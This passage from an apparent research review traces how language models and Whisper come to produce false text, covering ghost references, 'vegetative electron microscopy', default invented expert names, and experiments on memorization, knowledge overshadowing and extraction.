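Asking several models the same question is another way to screen references. In Naser's audit, 16.5 percent of the titles that only one model produced matched a database record. The share rose to 87.4 percent for titles that two models produced and 95.6 percent for titles that three or more produced. Repeating a prompt gave similar results. Of the citations that a model gave in only one of three runs, 28.6 percent matched a record, compared with 88.9 percent of those it gave in at least two. Xu and colleagues also found that valid citations recurred across runs more often than invalid ones.

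Part of this difference comes from how Naser counted. If a model garbles the title of a real paper, the garbled title will probably be unique to that model and may also fail the database match. It then counts as a title without support from other models, although the paper exists. Even so, the pattern is strong enough to help decide which references to check first.

Agreement between models is not independent confirmation that a reference is real, because the models learned from much of the same text. Agreement was highest between closely related models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54 percent of their combined titles, while most pairs shared between 15 and 25 percent. When several models give the same reference, the best explanation is usually that it was prominent in text they all trained on. Most prominent references are real, which is why filtering by agreement works.

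Errors can become prominent too, and some nonexistent references circulated long before chatbots. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited a real paper on image recognition under the same wrong title, "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real title does not mention data shift. Google Scholar listed 220 citations of the wrong version. They traced the probable source to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, where the button for copying a citation supplied the wrong title.

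Models trained on those papers could all reproduce the mistake without any of them inventing it. Two models may produce the same short package name by chance, but they will seldom produce the same full title and authors that way. If several models give the same detailed reference and no database has it, the databases may be incomplete, or the models may have learned the error from a common source. Searching older web pages for the exact title is then more informative than asking another model.

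## Individual errors traced to a source

Searches and audits count errors in bulk but seldom explain how any one arose. A few errors are odd enough that people have traced them back step by step. Some steps are much better supported than others. A step counts as shown if anyone can check it in a document or repeat it in a test, as inferred if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, and as guessed if it is merely plausible.

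### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about wastewater and reported it on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research. No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopes are standard laboratory instruments. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers scientific error and misconduct, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found the phrase in several other papers, most of them with authors from Iran.

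Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a page of a 1959 article, where "vegetative cell wall" in the left column is level with "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across both columns joins the words into a phrase that nobody wrote. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes this misreading in two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The link can be treated as shown because the columns are visible in the scans and a Google search for the phrase returns the 1959 article.

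In the Iranian papers, "vegetative electron microscopy" probably came instead from an error made before translation from Farsi. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a small slip would turn one into the other. Snoswell and colleagues give this explanation for two papers from 2017 and 2019. Retraction Watch's *Was nonsense ‘vegetative electron microscopy’ phrase a Farsi typo?* (2025) presents it as an alternative to "questionable use of AI".

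The Farsi link is inferred, but the evidence for it is good. It explains why so many of the authors were Iranian, which a misread page in an American journal does not. When the publisher MDPI corrected one of the papers, it replaced "vegetative" with "scanning", which is the word to expect if the link is real. The authors Retraction Watch contacted did not reply. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one of its journals as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose from bacteria. It later issued a correction.

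Snoswell and colleagues then tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving several models fragments of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable continuations all contained it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 produced it too.

These results show that the later models predict the phrase in that context. But a fragment of the source is a strong cue, so the models might not use the phrase when somebody asks an ordinary question about microscopes. Snoswell and colleagues do not report how many prompts they tried, or how the models handled similar nonsense phrases that were not in any source.

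How the phrase reached the models is less certain. Snoswell and colleagues compared what developers had disclosed about their training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. This inference is fairly weak because GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in size as well as in data. Even if the phrase did come from Common Crawl, the models could have learned it from the scanned articles, the Iranian papers or both. A researcher could test this more directly with an open-corpus model such as OLMo, by searching its corpus for each source and then giving the model the same fragments.

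The last link, that models put the phrase into recent papers, is only a guess. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, which had become more frequent in the 2020s. That timing fits the spread of language models, but also authors repeating the translation error or copying each other. A Retraction Watch reader pointed to a 2020 paper with the phrase in its online abstract, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

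GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, and there appears to be no published test of a model released in 2026. Such a test would now be harder to interpret, because a newer model may have learned the phrase from news stories that call it nonsense. Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering out every page with the phrase would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

### Subtitles for silence

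Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, turns audio into text. One part encodes the sound, and another uses that encoding and the text so far to produce the transcript token by token, much as a language model does. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) explain in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that the second part also estimates the probability that there is no speech. If the estimate is too low, Whisper can produce a fluent transcript from barking, fan noise or silence.

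Errors of this kind are easy to count, because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran the large-v3 version on 301,317 such recordings. Most came from public collections of everyday sounds, from which they had removed anything labelled as speech, singing or music. About 9,300 were artificial noise or silence. Whisper produced text for 121,378 of the recordings, or 40.3 percent. Some phrases came up again and again:

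| Text | Share of all false transcripts |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| I'm not sure what I'm doing here | 0.54% |
| meow | 0.48% |
| subtitles by the Amara.org community | 0.46% |

Barański and colleagues infer from the most common phrases that Whisper's training data included transcripts of videos. OpenAI has not published that data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it contains those phrases.

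The subtitle credit is the best evidence in the table, though it is the rarest phrase there. Amara is a website where volunteers write subtitles. Hardly anyone says "subtitles by the Amara.org community" aloud. The line appears on screen, often after the last speaker has finished, so a subtitle file can pair it with silence or background noise. A model trained on many such files would learn to produce the credit when given silence. Another of the 30 most common outputs, "transcript Emily Beynon", also looks like a credit. "Thanks for watching" fits the end of an online video but could come from elsewhere, and "thank you" is so common in English that it is almost no evidence of a particular source.

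Other experiments in the same study support this account. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 recordings to fixed lengths. Whisper produced text for 52 percent of them at one second, 12 percent at ten seconds and 62 percent at thirty. At one second and at thirty, about 84 percent of the false transcripts were among the 30 most common, compared with 47 percent at ten seconds. The same recording often gave different text at different lengths, so the wording depended little on the sound.

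They also added either silence or other sounds to clips of real speech, and flagged a transcript if it looped or contained a phrase from their list of typical false outputs. A listed phrase appeared in 67.5 percent of the flagged transcripts when they had added silence, but in only 21.6 percent when they had added other sounds. One would expect this difference if the model had learned to associate such phrases with silence.

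If the inference is right, these outputs are training text attached to the wrong recording, and the credit was accurate for its original video. But this cannot explain everything Whisper produces when there is no speech. About 40,000 of the false transcripts, a third of the total, occurred only once, and some were obscene threats with no obvious connection to subtitles. "Meow" may be a reasonable transcription of a cat.

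Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that large-v3 still produced text for 44 percent of 800 clips of environmental sound and 76 percent of a larger set of city sounds, even with its built-in silence filter. Developers can reduce the rate in several ways, including fine-tuning the model on non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts.

### Ghost references before and after chatbots

A ghost reference is a citation to a work that never existed. One of the best-known examples, which is much older than ChatGPT, cites "The art of writing a scientific article", by J. Van der Geer and two others, in the *Journal of Science Communications*.

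Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) reported that the statistician Pieter Kroonenberg could not find an article for which the Web of Science database listed almost 400 citations. Neither the article nor its journal exists. Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of management, showed that the reference came from Elsevier's instructions for authors, where it illustrated how to format a reference.

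Harzing suspected that the reference got into so many papers because authors used a template and left the sample in place. This inference is well supported. Nearly 90 percent of the citing works were conference papers, and nearly two-thirds were in Procedia, an Elsevier series of conference proceedings. Several authors told Retraction Watch that they had cited it by mistake. Even so, fewer than one in 200 Procedia papers contained it.

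If a chatbot produced this reference today, the reference could be misplaced text from Elsevier's instructions or an error copied from a conference paper.

Google Scholar can make ghost references look more credible, as the librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025). The service extracts references from the scholarly documents it collects and tries to match each one to a document it already has. When it finds no match, it may create a record from the reference alone, labelled "[CITATION]". The record usually has no link and never has an abstract, because Google Scholar has not seen the work. Such records are useful for old printed books, but they also allow a nonexistent paper to acquire an entry and a growing citation count. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two other large indexes, do not seem to create them.

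Tay's own example was a nonexistent work on education with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, so Tay thought that people had probably created the reference before chatbots were common. A reader who checked the citing papers disagreed in a comment on Tay's article. All 41 that the reader could trace were from 31 December 2023 or later, and the one listed under 2021 was submitted in 2025. It is therefore hard to judge from Google Scholar's dates whether a ghost reference predates chatbots. The reference also appeared in at least 30 versions, with different subtitles, years and publishers. Authors who copy from one another mostly repeat the same wording, so this variety suggests that chatbots made up many of the versions separately.

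A chatbot that can search the web can repeat a ghost reference it didn't learn in training. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the education example, it said the work existed and linked to a page that only cited it.

Tay thinks it unlikely that models also learn ghost references during training, because each one makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalled little-cited papers poorly gives this view some support. If ghost references behave like real ones, a typical one with a handful of citations is too rare for a model to reproduce accurately.

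But the Van der Geer reference, with almost 400 citations, is much more common than that. Its wording was also nearly the same each time, which should make it easier to memorize. And "vegetative electron microscopy" was in only a few papers when OpenAI trained GPT-3, yet GPT-3 could complete it. Three words after a strong cue are much easier to reproduce than a whole reference, so this example only partly answers Tay. Tay is probably right about most ghost references and wrong about a few popular ones.

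Nobody seems to have run the direct test. Tay suggests checking whether models produce old ghost references more often than one would expect from their frequency in the literature. If a model's training corpus is public, a researcher could also count how often each ghost reference appears in it and use newly invented references in the same style as controls.

### Elena Vasquez, an expert with no known original

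"Dr. Elena Vasquez" appears on many unrelated websites as a volcano expert, a clinician and a researcher in various fields. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced the name to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They asked each of nine Claude versions for a fictional expert 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used the name in 66 percent of its answers, and the other eight used it in 6 to 30 percent.

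In the same kind of test, other companies' models repeated different names. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its expert Aris Thorne 93 percent of the time, and OpenAI's models often used the name Elara Voss, up to 23 percent of the time.

The prompts asked for fictional people, so the models made no mistake here. The names become false when someone presents them as real. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a public research repository, attributed to two nonexistent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although they had searched only by journal name. Most records had publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but almost all were added in March and April 2026. According to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, a company that sold supposedly human-made medical research also listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder and removed the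 name after the outlet's report.

There is solid evidence that the name Elena Vasquez reached web pages from models, but for any single page this is an inference, because real people have that name. The name has not been traced back to training data, since no known text from before the models mentions this expert. The misread 1950s articles and Elsevier's sample reference, by contrast, are publicly available.

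People have proposed sources for the other names. One blogger traced "Thorne" to a collection of science fiction descriptions in which "Dr. Thorne" appears 204 times. Another suggested that "Elara Voss" combines Lilian Voss, from the game *World of Warcraft*, with Elara Dorne, from a *Star Wars* game. If so, the name would be a recombination. Both explanations are guesses, and short names are easy to match with something. Brzozowski and Chung argue that frequency in the training data can't be the whole explanation for Aris Thorne, since Gemini uses the full name far more consistently than the data would suggest. They concede that one of these default names could have come from a real researcher.

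Each model family has its own most frequent names, although all of these models learned from large amounts of similar web text. If a name were frequent because it was prominent on the web, several families should share it. The cause is therefore more likely to be something that differs between companies, such as post-training, although nobody has tested this.

A fixed pair of names could also point to a single source, such as a novel with two main characters. Brzozowski and Chung report that Claude often combines Elena Vasquez with a colleague, Marcus Chen, but both names are common in its answers. Judging by their figures for the nine versions, the two names appeared together in 26 of 270 answers, compared with about 13 if the choices had been independent. The association is real but hardly strong enough to suggest that Claude is copying a particular pair.

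The name Elena Vasquez became much less common after Claude Sonnet 4. Brzozowski and Chung interpret this as deliberate suppression by the developer. That is a guess, because a change in training data could have had the same effect. Many differences between later versions are too small to interpret, since 6 percent of 30 answers is only two.

### How false text returns to training data

False references now reach the scientific literature in large numbers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four repositories. Some titles had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers subtracted the rate of unmatched titles from before language models became common. This gave an estimate of 146,932 nonexistent references for 2025, assuming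 that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

By August 2025, the excess was between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of references in three of the repositories and 1.9 percent in SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. Most affected papers had only a few fabricated references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of the extreme exceptions, a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

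Peer review does not remove most nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the nonexistent references remained. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked individual references using a stricter method. They found at least two likely hallucinated references in about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security.

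Zhao and colleagues' estimate probably misses the most widely circulated ghost references, because they accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, as it does for the Van der Geer article. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works they could not match to any real publication. People may have made some of the false references, as İlter notes of the chimeric ones. But models are the likely cause of the overall increase, which has been sharp since 2023 and concentrated in papers with signs of AI-assisted writing.

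Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, because developers often train models on the same open-access papers. The loop requires that the false references be in the training corpus and that the model learn them. The evidence for each step is mixed.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched public datasets for known errors and found about 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers in OLMo's Dolma corpus. In a sample of them, 79 percent had no indication of the retraction in the collection. Gracia also checked 2,082 passages of European Union law that officials had later corrected, and found 95.5 percent of them uncorrected in a legal training dataset. False statements in the body of a document can evidently stay in a corpus for years.

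Of 3,001 papers that Gracia checked in peS2o, only three still had a references section. A ghost reference that appears only in reference lists would therefore rarely reach a model through this collection, although it could through web pages.

Web data also goes through filters, which remove most nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless text. Common Crawl had captured 36 of these pages in two of its 2025 crawls, but only one was in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. That page included a sentence about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with 98.5 percent confidence. Fluent false references would probably pass such filters more easily than nonsense. The same result weakens the case for Common Crawl as the source of the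 error in the microscopy example, since a page can be in the archive without being in any model's training data.

Even an error that is in the corpus may have little effect on the model. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about serious errors in official texts. Of the answers that matched either the corrected or the uncorrected version, 45 percent matched the uncorrected one, about what random choice would give. Gracia then compared a model trained on legal text with the general model it was based on, expecting the legal model to favour the uncorrected passages by at least five percentage points more, but it did not. The legal model was small and of an older type, so the result does not rule out an effect in larger models. Gracia also relied on an AI model for nearly all the readings.

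There is better evidence of transmission when one model is fine-tuned on another's text. In an earlier project that led to their study, Brzozowski and Chung examined models fine-tuned on text that Claude had written. The name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", which appeared in Claude's answers before Elena Vasquez did, turned up in the fine-tuned models across five unrelated subjects. A false detail can clearly pass from one model to another this way, but it is unknown whether this also happens when a few thousand such pages are scattered among hundreds of millions. Brzozowski told 404 Media that the names may soon stop identifying particular models, because text containing them is now entering the training data of all models.

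Traced cases like these don't show how common copying is, because people investigate errors that look strange and are easy to search for. "Vegetative electron microscopy" has no legitimate use, so almost every occurrence of it is a clue. A wrong birth year copied from an old web page looks just like a guess. Investigators also tend to publish the searches that succeed. Even the Whisper study, which counts every recording, reports only the rate of false transcripts, not the share that came from subtitles. A dozen successful traces would be equally consistent with copying causing 1 percent of false outputs or half of them. To estimate the share, someone would have to draw false outputs at random, try to trace every one and report the failures too.

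## Controlled training experiments

Finding a false statement in a training corpus doesn't show that the model learned it there. Researchers who choose the training text can test this by training one model with the text and another without it. Such experiments have shown that bad training text can cause models to produce falsehoods the text doesn't contain, and that models can memorize falsehoods they generated themselves.

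### Translations unrelated to the original

Some of the earliest evidence comes from machine translation. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, trained ten German-to-English models on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. To measure counterfactual memorization, they compared translations by models trained with and without each pair. They then took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random others, and added 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of each. They counted a hallucination when a model had translated the original adequately but its new translation shared almost no wording with the old one.

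At least one of the added words caused a hallucination in 51 of the 100 memorized sentences, but in only one of the others. A different overlap-based measure of memorization gave 42 and two, and one that credited only exact translations gave eight and four. Some of the memorized sentences were also odd, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", whose English version was "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Odd sentences may be more prone to hallucination even when they aren't memorized, so this comparison doesn't prove that memorization caused the failures. Misspelling or capitalizing random words produced similar failures in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023).

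A second experiment by Raunak and colleagues is stronger evidence of cause, because they changed the training text itself. They added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs, about 12 percent of the total, and tested the resulting models on 21 German sentences that were not in the training data:

| Wrong pairs added | Hallucinated translations | Exact copies of a training sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
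| 21,000 German sentences, each with a different unrelated English sentence | 7 | 0 |
| 21 English sentences, each paired with 1,000 unrelated German sentences | 9 | 8 |

When the wrong pairs repeated English sentences, nearly all the hallucinations were sentences copied from the training data that had nothing to do with the German. When every wrong pair was different, the model hallucinated almost as often but copied nothing. A corpus search would find no source for those seven outputs, even though wrong training text caused them.

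The effects were weaker from English to German, with three and two hallucinations instead of seven and nine. The models' scores on an ordinary test set barely changed, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

Developers commonly train new models on an older model's translations. Raunak and colleagues also tested this practice and found evidence that the older model can multiply errors in the new model's training data. An automatic check found 41 likely hallucinations in the original sentence pairs. The count rose to 120 when a model trained without the wrong pairs retranslated the same German text, and to 688 when the model trained on the repeated English sentences did so.

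### Familiar conclusions and irrelevant premises

Memorized text can also lead a model to misjudge a document in the prompt. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could tell if a conclusion followed from a premise, then replaced the premises with others that did not imply the conclusions. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply that he is a politician from Texas, so a model that accepts the inference is wrong, even though the conclusion is true.

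McKenna and colleagues tested whether models accept a conclusion more readily when it is attested, meaning that the training data contains it in some form. They had no practical way to search the training data, so they asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to accept a conclusion from an irrelevant premise when it had called that conclusion true. The factor was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. They call this tendency attestation bias.

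Replacing the names in an inference with others of the same type leaves its logic unchanged, but the share of valid inferences GPT-3.5 recognized fell from 92.3 percent to 66.5 percent when the new names were rare and to 55.3 percent when they were common. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when attestation pointed to the right answer and 10.8 when it pointed to the wrong one.

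This was a prompting study, so it can't identify the text responsible. A model may also call a statement true because it is plausible, without having memorized it. When McKenna and colleagues checked the replacement premises by hand, they found that 9.6 percent supported the conclusion. Still, LLaMA and PaLM, which had no post-training, had the same bias as GPT-3.5, so pretraining is the likely source. The bias could explain some of the outside facts that models add to summaries, since a model may treat a familiar fact as supported by an article that never mentions it.

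### Falsehoods that a model learns from itself

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Anirudh Atmakuru and Tanya Goyal studied a source of memorized text that earlier work had overlooked, the model's own reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. During reinforcement learning, the training software samples several attempts at each question, eight in this study, and rewards those with the right final answer. It then makes every token of a rewarded attempt more probable, including the tokens of any false statement in the reasoning. In one illustration, a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back and correctly answers "Mount Everest", so the reward reinforces the Arizona claim along with the answer.

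To measure the effect, Atmakuru and Goyal turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one of four options. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and calculated a memorization score:

m(h) = average of a(M, h) over the checkpoints after the update − a(M, h) at the last checkpoint before it

The value a(M, h) is 1 if the model at checkpoint M chooses the false statement h, and 0 if it doesn't. For instance, if the model did not choose h before the update but chose it at three of the five later checkpoints, the score is 0.6, or 60 percentage points.

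They trained six models from the Qwen and Olmo families, with up to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set came from QuALITY, which asks about particular stories and articles, and the models first trained on those texts. The other came from TriviaQA, a collection of general knowledge questions. As a control, Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements from the models' attempts at 1,000 other questions per dataset, which were never part of the training. They also tested false statements from attempts that had ended in a wrong answer. The average scores, in percentage points, were:

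| Source of the false statement | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Training question, right final answer | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| Training question, wrong final answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |
| Held-out question | 0.47 | −0.13 |

Recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose for every model on both datasets, by an average of 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for the held-out ones. The wrong-answer results also come from training questions, so those scores should have risen too if practice on the questions were enough to make a model memorize a falsehood.

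Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points for any model. This makes sense because the reward applies to the whole attempt, with no separate treatment for a retracted sentence.

Memorization was strongest for the hardest questions. The training algorithm, GRPO, offers a possible explanation, because it weights each attempt by its advantage:

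advantage = (reward − average reward for that question) / standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. A right answer then has an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only one in eight attempts, and about 0.4 if seven of the eight are right. A falsehood in the only successful attempt at a hard question therefore gets about seven times as much reinforcement as a falsehood in one of seven successful attempts at an easier question.

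The effect also lasted through a second pass over the training questions. A standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model reduced the effect by only about half a point, and training with PPO, another common algorithm, gave similar scores.

Atmakuru and Goyal then replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", which they treat as abstention. After training with the reward, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often on average. The rate did not change consistently for the held-out falsehoods.

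The main limitation is that choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the scores don't show how often the models would repeat these statements in ordinary answers. The models' probability of generating the false statements after the original question also rose, but this measure, though closer to free writing, doesn't test it. None of the 200 multiple-choice questions sampled from QuALITY offered the true answer, so a higher score on that dataset means only that the model preferred its own falsehood to other false options.

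The true answer was available in 39 of 200 sampled TriviaQA questions. Models chose it 27 times before the first pass of training and 15 times after, while they chose the rewarded falsehood 8 times before and 14 times after. The sample is small, but this shift is the clearest sign that the training replaced correct answers with false ones.

Training mostly strengthened tendencies that the models already had. Before the update, they chose the falsehood on 35 to 48 percent of the TriviaQA questions and 61 to 80 percent of the QuALITY ones, depending on the model. Some of the falsehoods may have come from the pretraining corpus, but that is unlikely for many of the QuALITY statements, which describe invented events in particular stories.

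A model can therefore memorize a false statement that no person ever wrote, and a search of human-written text would miss it. HALoGEN's method would label such an error Type C, a fabrication, although the model had in effect trained on it. A search could find the source only if the developer had saved the text that the model generated during reinforcement learning. This is speculation, but the same process might explain why each company's models favour their own invented names, such as Elena Vasquez.

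### Inserting texts a chosen number of times

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct test of how much repetition memorization requires. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they trained a second version with extra texts inserted, including book passages, made-up biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment matters because, in an ordinary corpus, a text that appears often may also be simpler or more predictable than a rare one.

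Even one copy improved the models' accuracy on some test questions. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus got a missing detail right almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. A model may therefore have memorized a fact but fail to produce it in response to a short question.

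Some details, such as occupations and email addresses, also behaved differently from others in the same biography. Niimi attributed similar unevenness in GPT-4.1's references to how often each detail appears in print. But in Hubble, all the details in a biography appeared equally often, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and the larger model memorized texts after fewer copies. Timing also made a big difference. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies throughout training.

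A text can also influence a model before the model can reproduce it. For Wikipedia passages, four copies in the training data measurably raised the probability one model assigned to them, but exact reproduction became more common only at 16 copies. This is one reason that a model's failure to complete a passage is weak evidence that the passage did not influence it.

Memorizing correct text sometimes caused wrong answers. WinoGrande is a test made of paired sentences in which a small change in wording reverses the answer. After training on one sentence of a pair with its correct answer, the models did worse on the other sentence than on pairs they had never seen. They probably repeated the memorized answer because the two sentences looked alike.

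Wei and colleagues' design would suit Tay's question about whether models learn ghost references, although their own experiment did not insert false references. A researcher could insert fictitious references into the training data different numbers of times, leave out others written in the same style, and ask the trained models for papers on those subjects.

### Strong associations that override the right answer

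The WinoGrande errors are examples of a more general effect, in which a strong association displaces the correct answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied this effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) by training models from scratch on statements that shared most of their wording but had different endings. In one of their examples, if "Happy New Year" is much more common in training than "Happy Groundhog Day", a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", joining the start of one correct training statement to the end of another.

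The common statements outnumbered the rare ones by between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1. Over this range, the hallucination rate followed a simple rule:

R = α log(P / P₀)

P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants estimated from the data. R is the rate at which the model gives the common ending to the rare statement, divided by the rate at which it completes the common statement correctly. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in P raises R by the same amount. R also rose with the logarithm of model size, and with the length of the whole prompt relative to the length of the words that distinguish the two statements. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on made-up facts in ordinary language, the rule predicted the hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8.0 percent.

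This kind of override is a tested mechanism for recombination, and it fits false references well. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. An override keeps each detail intact, unlike the blending in Hoover and colleagues' associative memory. The mechanism also fits Sindlinger and colleagues' finding that a model got the Czech capital right only after they had removed the training sentences about Warsaw.

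Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, ran a similar experiment on already pretrained models. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth. During further training, they varied how often each person appeared with one of the shared facts. A shared fact should not help a model choose between the two people, but it shifted the model's preference toward the person it had appeared with more often, and the shift grew as the exposure became more unequal. It grew from 0.03 to 0.23 in a Qwen2.5 model, from 0.01 to 0.56 in a Ministral-3 model and only from 0.00 to 0.06 in a Llama-3.2 model. These are differences in log-probability per token, so they don't show how many answers would change.

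Strong associations also help models answer correctly. In real questions about scientists, Tong and colleagues found that details such as awards and universities were about as strongly tied to one candidate when the model was right as when it was wrong. A larger difference was that pairs of details pointed to opposite answers more often when the model was wrong (19.3 percent) than when it was right (13.7 percent).

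There is evidence of overrides in much larger models too. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. They asked models from four companies to choose between the two names without searching the web:

| Model | Errors with less reasoning | Errors with more reasoning |
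|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |

Hu and colleagues also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. Depending on the model and setting, 36 to 80 percent of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both questions correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain many of the mistakes. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors. Gemini's low rates are harder to interpret because they used a Gemini model to help write the questions.

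The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two scientists, so they were not simply choosing the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from specific associations, such as a scientist's link with a particular award. They could not test this directly because the training data is secret.

### From small models to large ones

Hubble's results are a better guide to the direction of each effect than to the number of copies a commercial model would need. The largest Hubble corpus had 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, and the translation models had 42 million parameters. If only a text's share of the corpus mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, and even the Van der Geer reference, with almost 400 citations, might be too rare to memorize well. But larger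 models need fewer copies, and the citations may be concentrated late in training or repeated on many web pages.

The link between model size and overrides is less certain. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on at most about 20 million tokens of artificial text, far less than such models normally need. A large model with ordinary training data might distinguish similar facts more easily. The results on scientists show that overrides still occur in large models, but not that they become more common with size.

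Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment is closer to current practice because it used recent models and standard training methods. The effect did not consistently shrink as the models got larger. However, they trained only on knowledge questions, while developers also use many mathematics and programming problems, where the reasoning may contain fewer false statements about the world. A developer could measure the effect in a commercial model by saving the reasoning from a training run, identifying the false statements, and checking how often the finished model repeats them in ordinary answers.

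## Extraction studies: how much text models reproduce

Extraction studies measure memorization in a finished model, without training a new one. They found that a model can memorize one novel almost completely and hardly any of another. Their methods help distinguish copied text from invented text, but readers can't infer from the reported rates how many false outputs are copies.

### Completing a passage

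In the usual test, researchers take a 100-token passage from the training corpus and give the model the first 50 tokens. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly. In most early studies, the model always generated the most probable next token, so each passage needed only one attempt.

That procedure can miss memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that the open model Pythia 12B continued correctly for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the model picked a different one and its output diverged from the original. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of getting all 50 tokens right, because it would sometimes pick the correct 37th token.

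Hayes and colleagues therefore measured the probability p that one sample yields the passage. Software can calculate p without generating any text, by feeding the model the whole passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens. Each sample misses the passage with probability 1 − p, so n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives:

probability of at least one success in n samples = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

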